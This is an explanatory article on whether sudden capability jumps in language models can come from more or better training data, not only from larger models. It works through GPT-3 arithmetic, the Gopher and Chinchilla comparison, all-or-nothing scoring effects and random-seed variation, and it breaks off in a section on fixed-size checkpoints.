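# Do Sudden Capability Jumps Also Come from More or Better Training Data?

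## What is an emergent jump, and what exactly is being scaled?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then test it on tasks such as arithmetic, translation or exam questions. Larger models usually do better, and on many tasks the improvement is gradual enough to roughly predict a larger model's score from the scores of a few smaller ones. But on some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, models ten or a hundred times larger do no better either, and then an even larger one does the task well.

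Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They described performance as staying near random up to some critical scale, then rising well above random in a way that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, surveyed the competing definitions and found this one the most used in academic work.

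The definition of an emergent jump refers to model size, but the same pattern could occur with other quantities. Performance stays near chance as some quantity grows, then rises sharply once that quantity passes a threshold. The quantity could be the size of the model, the computation used to train it, or some measure of its training data, though whether data can produce such a jump is an open question.

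### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

The usual example comes from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and gave each version 2,000 random addition problems with numbers below 1,000. Only the exact answer counted, so random guessing would score practically zero. None of the models had any special training in arithmetic. They relied on in-context learning, which means solving a task from instructions or worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Here the prompt held 50 solved problems, followed by the one to complete.

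*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the addition problems right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion parameters, or about 2·10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Memorization does not explain the result, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the test's 2,000 problems in the training text, and the model's wrong answers were often calculation errors, such as not carrying a one.

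No version of GPT-3 lies between 13 and 175 billion parameters, however, so the steepest part of the curve is a line between two points. Accuracy may have risen steadily across that thirteenfold gap or jumped somewhere within it. This probably explains why Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, could describe multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters and jumping from there, although the 13-billion model already scored above the floor on three-digit problems. The threshold also depends on the difficulty of the task. The 13-billion model already scored 55.5% on two-digit addition, while Wei and colleagues put the threshold for four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. Researchers also dispute whether all-or-nothing scoring makes such rises look steeper than they are, and this dispute concerns data as much as size.

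A threshold of 13 billion parameters therefore describes one family of models on one test. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better training data might produce it in a smaller model or in a training run that uses less compute. To see how, we need to separate the different things "scale" can mean.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

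Three numbers describe the size of a training run. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of model size. The number of tokens processed, D, is the amount of text the model trains on, counting repeats. A token is a word or a piece of one, and GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, often written as FLOPs (floating-point operations).

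For a standard language model, C follows from N and D by a rule of thumb. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. To predict one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training must then work backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the prediction, so four operations more. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

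C ≈ 6 × N × D

The count leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in models like theirs.

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15·10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Brown and colleagues reported 3.14·10^23, using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The same calculation for the 13-billion-parameter version gives about 2.3·10^22 FLOPs, which is the threshold for three-digit addition expressed in compute instead of parameters.

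A developer can choose only two of the three axes freely, because N and D together determine C. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examines how best to divide a given C between N and D. It compares Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two models used roughly the same compute, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Compute alone therefore does not determine what a model can do.

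No experiment can raise D while holding both N and C fixed. If D doubles and N stays fixed, compute doubles too, so any jump in capability coincides with an increase in compute. If D doubles and C stays fixed, N must halve. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to parameters. A plot of performance against either shows the same curve, and a plot against D would put all eight points in a vertical line. Many model families of the time shared this design, which is the reason Wei and colleagues gave for not plotting curves against data.

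### Pretraining loss and its smooth fall

During training, developers track the pretraining loss, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually followed. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was one.

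Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the scaled quantity multiplies the loss by the same factor:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and tokenization. With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The exponent for dataset size was 0.095, so doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.94. These gains are small, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its account of the same laws, but they continued over several orders of magnitude.

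Each of these laws holds only while the other resource is plentiful. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the two dependences into one formula, with D as tokens processed:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no one can foresee every word of a text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training on a finite sample. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to several hundred training runs. If only D grows, B/D^β shrinks towards zero while A/N^α stays the same, so the gains taper off and the model's size becomes the bottleneck, the resource that limits performance.

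The formula has no jumps, but an ability can still appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and addition problems are a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at addition to mastering it while the average hardly moves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season.

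Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting values. Some abilities appeared suddenly when the network learned the attention patterns the task requires, and the point in training at which this happened varied by chance. A curve with one training run per size therefore cannot separate the effect of scale from the effect of the random starting values.

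### Five ways to change the data

The two best-known scaling studies use D, which has stood for "data" so far, to mean different things. For Hoffmann and colleagues it is the number of tokens processed, which was always fewer than their corpus contained, so doubling D means training for longer. Kaplan and colleagues use it for the size of the dataset, which they varied from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, so doubling it means collecting more text. Their standard run processed about 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long), so even the full dataset went through the model nearly six times.

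The training mix of GPT-3, in the figures that Brown and colleagues give, shows how far such quantities can drift apart:

| Source | Passes through the source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (English) | 3.4 | 3 billion | 3% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 0.44 | 410 billion | 60% |
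| Books2 | 0.43 | 55 billion | 8% |

More data can mean more tokens processed. A longer run raises this number whether or not the text is new.

More data can also mean more distinct text, with repeats counted once. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the Common Crawl pages, so its 300 billion tokens contained only about 240 billion distinct ones. Repeating a corpus increases the number of tokens processed but adds no distinct text. Replacing the repeats with new pages adds distinct text without changing the number of tokens processed or the compute.

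Task diversity, the number of different tasks in the data, is another separate quantity. A billion distinct addition problems are all examples of one task. Replacing most of them with subtraction, sorting and translation problems would increase task diversity without necessarily changing the amount of text. Researchers can count tasks exactly when they write the training data themselves, but they can only guess at the number in web text, since a single page of recipes may involve converting units, ordering steps and several other tasks.

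Finally, "more data" may mean a larger share of data from one source. The mixing ratio, r, is the fraction of training tokens that come from that source. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the text available for GPT-3 but 3% of the text used in training, because OpenAI sampled it more heavily. Raising r leaves total tokens and compute unchanged but reduces the share left for other sources. It also raises exposure frequency, which is how often a given fact or skill from that source appears per unit of training data.

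Data quality belongs beside these four, although it adds no data. It covers any change made by filtering, rewriting or selecting data while the number of tokens stays fixed. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) extended Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which uses model size and data volume, by adding a variable for quality, Q. They lowered Q by adding measured amounts of noise to the training data, and the loss changed predictably.

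An experiment on any one of these changes can mislead about the others. Suppose a developer triples a corpus by adding web pages that contain no arithmetic, and the model's accuracy on addition stays at chance. The amount of distinct data has tripled, but the share of arithmetic has dropped by two thirds, so the result doesn't show what more addition problems would have done. Or suppose a longer run does produce a jump. If the run also included new text, longer training and new examples are both possible causes. Telling them apart would require a second run of the same length that repeats the old text.

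Large commercial models are poorly suited to such comparisons because their developers change several things at once. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed near chance, while a version of Google's PaLM with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute than either did better. This may be evidence that data can substitute for size, but the models differed in several ways. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Its training text contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's and may have been of higher quality, and its designers also changed how the model splits up numbers. Wei and colleagues say no study has tested these differences one by one, because training that many large models would cost too much.

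## Why did the first studies leave dataset size off the axis?

Wei and colleagues trained no new models for their 2022 paper. They gathered published test scores for existing models and plotted each score against the compute that had gone into training. An appendix repeats the plots with parameters on the horizontal axis. They made no such plots for dataset size, and the token counts they list show how little most families would have given them to plot:

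| Family | Parameters | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion at every size |
| PaLM (Google) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion at every size |
| Anthropic's language model | 800 million to 52 billion | 850 billion at every size |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 417 million to 280 billion | 300 billion, but 325 billion for the largest |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 417 million to 70 billion | 199 billion to 1.34 trillion |
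| LaMDA (Google) | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 132 billion to 674 billion |

Developers held the amount of training text steady partly because of the advice at the time on how to allocate compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and token count should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 each. They observed that most large models had been trained on around 300 billion tokens even as parameter counts rose.

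### What the GPT-3 and LaMDA curves leave open

Training compute rose in step with parameters across the GPT-3 family, so the rise in three-digit addition accuracy at 13 billion parameters could mean that addition needs a network of about that size. It could equally mean that addition needs about 2.3·10^22 training operations, however a developer divides them between parameters and tokens.

OpenAI could have helped separate the effect of network size from the effects of compute and data by training GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version on about 580 billion tokens. That run would have used as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version did. If the smaller model had still failed at addition, its size would have been the more likely limit. If it had succeeded, the cause would have been either the extra compute or the extra text.

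The family also doesn't show the effect of changing the data in other ways. Brown and colleagues describe a single mixture of sources for all eight models, so the variety of tasks, the share of each source and the quality of the text stayed the same. Data must still have mattered, because the 175-billion-parameter model could not add before training and could add afterwards. Its accuracy rose at some point during those 300 billion tokens, but Brown and colleagues reported arithmetic scores only for finished models, so their results don't show whether the rise was sudden.

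LaMDA's results are harder to interpret because its token counts varied between models but didn't rise steadily with model size. Wei and colleagues place its jump on an arithmetic test at the model with about 68 billion parameters. They report that this model processed 292 billion tokens, while the next smaller one, with 29 billion parameters, processed 132 billion. Parameters and tokens both more than doubled across the jump, so the LaMDA curve supports a data explanation about as well as a size explanation. But tokens alone were not enough, since a LaMDA model with only 17 million parameters processed 313 billion tokens and still scored close to zero.

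### PaLM against larger models

The 14 tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version outdid the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. They include reading comprehension from a graduate admissions exam, cryptic crossword clues, guessing a film from emoji, and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues list 42 tasks in all that first rose above chance with PaLM, so the other 28 needed the 540-billion-parameter version. All three PaLM versions were trained on the same amount of text, so for those 28 tasks PaLM's data did not make up for a smaller network.

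How surprising the 14 successes are depends on how much compute each model used. PaLM 62B took 2.90·10^23 operations to train and GPT-3 took 3.14·10^23, a difference of 8%, so the two are better described as equal in compute. PaLM 62B has about a third as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens.

Published counts of LaMDA's training tokens conflict. Wei and colleagues list 674 billion tokens for the 137-billion-parameter model, which puts its compute at nearly twice PaLM's. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion, which would make its compute about half of PaLM's. If the lower count is right, PaLM used more compute than LaMDA to get its better results, and the comparison is much weaker evidence.

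Even the cleaner comparison, with GPT-3, can't isolate the effect of data, because the models also differ in other ways that nobody had tested one by one. PaLM's way of splitting up numbers probably explains little, since hardly any of the 14 tasks involve arithmetic. Differences in architecture or training method are harder to rule out. Wei and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which a short extra stage of training, with about 0.1% more compute, lifted a model above chance on several BIG-Bench tasks. That stage changed the training objective so that the model practised restoring missing pieces of text. If such a small change in method can produce a jump, PaLM's success on the 14 tasks may not have come from its data.

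Persian question-answering is more informative because PaLM models of different sizes were trained on the same text. The 62-billion-parameter model succeeded at the task, while the 8-billion-parameter model failed. GPT-3 and LaMDA also failed, despite their size. Wei and colleagues concluded that the task required both PaLM's dataset and 62 billion parameters.

The control supports the claim about size, at least for models trained on 780 billion tokens of that mixture. It does not show that 62 billion parameters is the minimum, because Google trained no PaLM between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and an 8-billion model might have succeeded with more Persian text. The claim about data is based on comparing PaLM with models of different design. It is plausible because PaLM's text was more multilingual than LaMDA's, but the cause could be the amount of Persian, the total number of tokens or something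 other than data.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on Gopher, makes a similar argument from RACE-h, a multiple-choice reading test written for high-school students. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher scored 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version, trained on the same dataset, scored 71.6%. Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on different text, scored only 47.9%. The report concluded that size and data were both necessary. The comparison within the Gopher family is sound, but the one with Megatron-Turing is weak because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, its developers used a different prompt format on this test.

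Wei and colleagues were therefore cautious about data. They suggested that better text might lower a threshold and that training a model of fixed size for longer on larger datasets might give it more abilities. Their most direct support was a 2021 experiment by Wei, Garrette, Linzen and Pavlick, which held a model's size and compute constant and found that the frequency of training examples affected whether it learned a grammatical rule.

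### Gopher and Chinchilla as a natural experiment

Gopher and Chinchilla, two large DeepMind models trained with equal compute, come closer to a controlled comparison than PaLM and GPT-3 do. Both trained on text from MassiveText, a collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens. That is large enough for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens to be mostly unrepeated text, so Chinchilla's training data had more distinct text than Gopher's as well as more tokens.

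| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, small version | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 1.28·10^22 | about 25% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.5·10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla, small version | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 8.5·10^21 | about 25% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.6·10^23 | 67.6% |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two and lost on four. DeepMind also changed the proportions of the data sources, the version of the training algorithm and how the model splits text into tokens. These changes were small compared with the differences between PaLM and GPT-3, and most of the gain probably comes from using the same compute to train a smaller network on more text.

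The gain from 60.0% to 67.6% shows that data can improve an ability that is already present, but it is not an emergent jump, because both models were far above chance. Locating a threshold requires a model just below it and another just above. In the Gopher family, the threshold for MMLU lies somewhere between 1.28·10^22 and 5.5·10^23 operations. In the Chinchilla family, it lies between 8.5·10^21 and 5.6·10^23. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the four scores are consistent with Chinchilla's extra text having lowered the threshold tenfold or having left it unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate sizes.

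Extra text also did not always produce an ability. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored no better than chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance after only 780 billion tokens. That version used more than four times as much compute as Chinchilla, so the result cannot separate the effect of model size from that of compute, but it is evidence against the idea that more tokens alone would have been enough.

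### How later definitions treat the axis

Later definitions of emergence mostly drop the preference for size and compute. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) allows a capability to emerge along any relevant axis, including the amount of data, which its own experiments vary. It also requires that several tasks improve sharply together and that the model has by then learned some structure in its data that those tasks depend on, such as the grammar of a language.

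Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the axis because "scaling" a language model doesn't vary a single quantity, as heating water varies temperature. It changes a mass of interdependent text, a network with billions of changing parameters, or both. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which the network has formed a simpler internal description of its task, one that predicts its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. This may be a better use of the word, but developers still need to know whether more text could bring a sudden rise in ability.

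*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that if developers had only ever used large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have counted as emergent. The early record on data had a similar gap, because few published test scores compared the same network after different amounts of training. Some researchers avoid choosing between model size and data by plotting ability against pretraining loss, which falls as either one increases.

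In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) revise the idea of emergence more radically, treating it as a change in the probability that a training run succeeds. To test this, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions, varying the share of questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better.

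A version with 1.5 billion parameters made the same transition at lower percentages of relevant data, so raising the percentage had much the same effect as enlarging the network. But most of this transition was relearning how to give a valid answer, which the original model could already do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a data threshold for learning a format than for acquiring knowledge.

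Two definitions of emergence from 2026 include training time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the "point of emergence" is the first training step at which a model of fixed size ranks the correct next token highest. If every step processes the same number of tokens, this point is also a threshold in tokens processed. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, write performance as a function of data size, model size and training steps. They call intelligence emergent if this function approaches a limit as all three grow without bound. The theory treats data size and model size alike, but a developer cannot work out from the existence of a limit at what finite scale a jump would begin.

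*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more useful for planning experiments because it defines a candidate for emergence by a sequence of models and a stated measure of ability. The models may differ in scale, training time, data diversity or something else. By this definition, the GPT-3 result concerns networks of increasing size that were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and given credit only for exact answers. Testing a claim about data requires a different sequence, in which the network stays the same size and the training text changes.

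## Can the way a test is scored create a jump along the data axis?

A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers this as an explanation for many reported emergent jumps. In this account, a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with scale, and the jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

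"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes the argument for parameters, but loss also follows a power law in dataset size, so the same algebra applies to data. The paper's experiments on language models compared models of different sizes and never varied the training data, so the argument for data rests only on the algebra.

### A ten-token answer

Suppose the error on each token of an answer falls as the amount of training data, D, grows:

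error = (D0/D)^0.3

Error here is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, as in pretraining loss. D0 is the amount of data at which the error equals 1. D can stand for tokens processed or for distinct data, provided the error falls smoothly with it. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−error). If the answer has ten tokens and every one must be right, the ten probabilities multiply:

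accuracy = exp(−10 × error)

| Training data | Error per token | Chance of one right token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1.00 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.00005 |
| 10·D0 | 0.50 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.007 |
| 100·D0 | 0.25 | 78% | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 1,000·D0 | 0.13 | 88% | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| 10,000·D0 | 0.06 | 94% | 0.6 | 0.53 |

When accuracy is plotted on a linear scale, with equal spacing for each tenfold increase in data, the first two points look like zero. The third is slightly higher, and the last two climb by 20 and then 25 percentage points. Most readers would put a threshold around 100·D0. On a logarithmic accuracy scale, the curve has no flat stretch. Accuracy grows almost 150-fold in the first step, then 12-fold, 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold, so the curve is steepest where the linear plot looks flat. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily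 throughout.

A short test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At D0 the model gets about one answer in 22,000 right, so it would score zero on almost any test. Even at 10·D0, it would score zero on a 100-question test about half the time.

The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but find that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

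A jump produced by this mechanism can only be so steep. Doubling the answer to 20 tokens moves the whole curve to the right without steepening it, so the model needs about ten times as much data for the same accuracy. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in data can raise accuracy by at most about 25 percentage points, and a doubling by at most about 8, however long the answer is. If accuracy rises more steeply than that, the error itself fell faster than the formula allows.

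GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose more steeply, from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. A formula of the same kind fits those two scores if the error on addition falls with an exponent of about 0.93. With that exponent, the formula gives about 1% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, which matches the score Berti and colleagues cite for a model of roughly that size. So the scores are consistent with smooth improvement. But the exponent is about twelve times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for average loss, and all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why addition would improve so much faster than text prediction in general.

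### Changing the score on the same outputs

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' outputs fixed and replaced exact-match accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. The sharp rise became a gradual improvement. With more test problems, they also found that every model scored above chance even on exact-match accuracy.

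They then looked at BIG-Bench, which supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the jumps researchers had labelled by hand appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

Multiple-choice grading is all-or-nothing in a different way, since the model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. The probability of the right option could rise from 26% to 34% without changing the score, if a wrong option stayed at 35%. This produces a jump in the average score only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same scale, and different questions usually switch at different scales.

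For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

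BIG-Bench has about 40 metrics per task and results from about ten model families, so some curves could look sharp by chance. All this is a strong reason not to infer a jump from an accuracy plot alone. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported jumps were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out real ones.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Berti and colleagues question how much of the jump in arithmetic disappeared. They argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plots with extra test problems use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. How sudden the rise looks in the worked example above also depends on the scale. The logarithmic plot is better for detecting early progress,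 while the linear plot is closer to what a user would notice.

Their third objection concerns the statistic used to find jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the full range of scores by the typical change between neighbouring models. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as a jump only if this value was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that pattern a jump.

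A few tasks jump even with partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, phonetic transcription and French-to-English translation. The translation example is weak, at least when it is scored with BLEU, which compares short word sequences with a reference translation. An output that shares no four-word sequence with the reference can score zero, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that a small change in the error per token changes the BLEU score sharply.

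Multiple-choice exams provide better evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the rise from chance on MMLU and on a Chinese exam persisted when they scored models by the probability given to the right option. They also explain why smooth improvement in the Brier score can mislead. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that starts out confidently wrong can improve towards 0.75 by becoming less confident, without knowing any more answers. LaMDA's smooth Brier curves may therefore partly reflect a loss of false confidence.

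Berti and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a jump caused by changing the mixing ratio of the training data also appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure of error on held-out text.

The repeated training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provide evidence about jumps that occur as a model processes more tokens. In one task, the model had to finish a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the network that were at most 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart. Transferring attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one reproduced most of the improvement, which is good evidence of a real change inside the network. But the researchers tracked one prompt at a time, and different prompts for the same task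 jumped at different steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. A probability can also look flat near zero while its logarithm is rising.

### When random seeds decide the outcome

Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the jump is real for each model but where it occurs is partly luck. A random seed is the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Most scaling plots use one seed per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

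At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of networks that scored above 20% and the average accuracy of those networks both rose gradually, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at a certain size. A researcher with only one network per size would probably see a similar jump.

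The same idea can be applied to data. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the share of successful runs at five increasing dataset sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%, even though each model scores either zero or 90%. A developer who trains one model at each dataset size will see a single jump from zero to 90% more than half the time, and another developer may see the jump at a different dataset size.

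Exact-match scoring did not create the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured each network by its largest error on any token of the answer, since one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong, and still found two groups. In their MMLU experiment with 80 retrained copies of one model, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of losses when questions made up 10% of the data (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss separated groups of models that all had accuracy near zero. The ordinary training loss of the 80 copies formed a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split.

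They did find one kind of threshold that did not depend on luck. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers. In a similar counting task, no one-layer network succeeded at any width, even though these networks scored almost perfectly on sequences of the lengths they had trained on. This minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A plot from a single seed can therefore make the required network size look much larger than it is, and the same could happen with the required amount of data.

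In their grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the data directly. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't swim can bark" into "Can the dog that can't swim bark?" A network can learn the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, or a simpler wrong rule, which moves the first one. The practice questions fitted both rules. The networks also had to copy other sentences, and the researchers varied only the share of these that had a clause embedded in the middle. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy on questions that distinguish the rules jumped from near zero to about 80%.

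Here the average jumped too, but it still described few of the networks well. Some scored zero and others between 80% and 100%, depending on which rule they had learned. Better data made success more likely, but some networks learned the wrong rule even when all the copied sentences had embedded clauses.

Averages can also hide an ability or make it seem to fade. When 90% of the sentences had embedded clauses, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored zero. An average of 70% could come from either pattern. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider because the share of successful runs dropped and then recovered, even though the successful runs kept improving.

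Pooling many different models can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang studied several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, sometimes wavy curves with no sharp transitions. Those models differed in training data as well as size. If better data lowers the threshold for some of them, the pooled curve will be smooth even if every model family has a jump.

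### Checks for a claimed data jump

Researchers should first check whether a claimed data jump still appears under a continuous score. For tests with exact answers, the average log-probability of the right answer is a good choice because it can show progress even while accuracy remains at zero. Researchers should compare it with the score for guessing, for the reason Du and colleagues give about Brier scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts and testing with and without worked examples, since a model may have learned how to use the examples or the answer format rather than the skill itself.

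Studies should also train with several seeds at each dataset size, and report the share of successful runs separately from how well those runs did. A handful of seeds may not be enough near the threshold. If one run in ten succeeds, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, and even 20 runs will all fail 12% of the time. Training a large model from scratch 20 times takes too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues reset only the final layers of an existing model and then continued training the whole network. But this shows how reliably a model relearns a skill, which may differ from how reliably it learns one from scratch.

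Finally, the dataset sizes need to be close together around the threshold, and the test needs enough questions to measure low scores. With only D0 and 10,000·D0 from the worked example, accuracy would go from zero to 53%, and we would have to guess the path between them. Doubling the data at each step is much more informative. If the error falls with an exponent of 0.3, exact-match scoring cannot add more than 8 points per doubling, so a 40-point rise over one doubling would need another explanation. For tokens processed, copies of the model saved during a single training run can supply the extra measurements, but every change to the distinct data or the mixing ratio requires a new run.

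## What happens when a model of fixed size is trained on more text?

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. All the checkpoints from one run have the same number of parameters and differ only in how long the model has trained. If the early checkpoints fail at a task and the later ones succeed, a difference in model size cannot be the reason.

### Pretraining loss as a common scale

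Du and colleagues used checkpoints to find out whether it matters how a model reaches a given pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint six tests in English and six in Chinese, covering factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, what pronouns refer to, exams and math word problems.

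On a plot of score against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model that had trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a larger model that had reached it sooner. Among 28 more models trained from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion training tokens, those with the same loss again got about the same scores.

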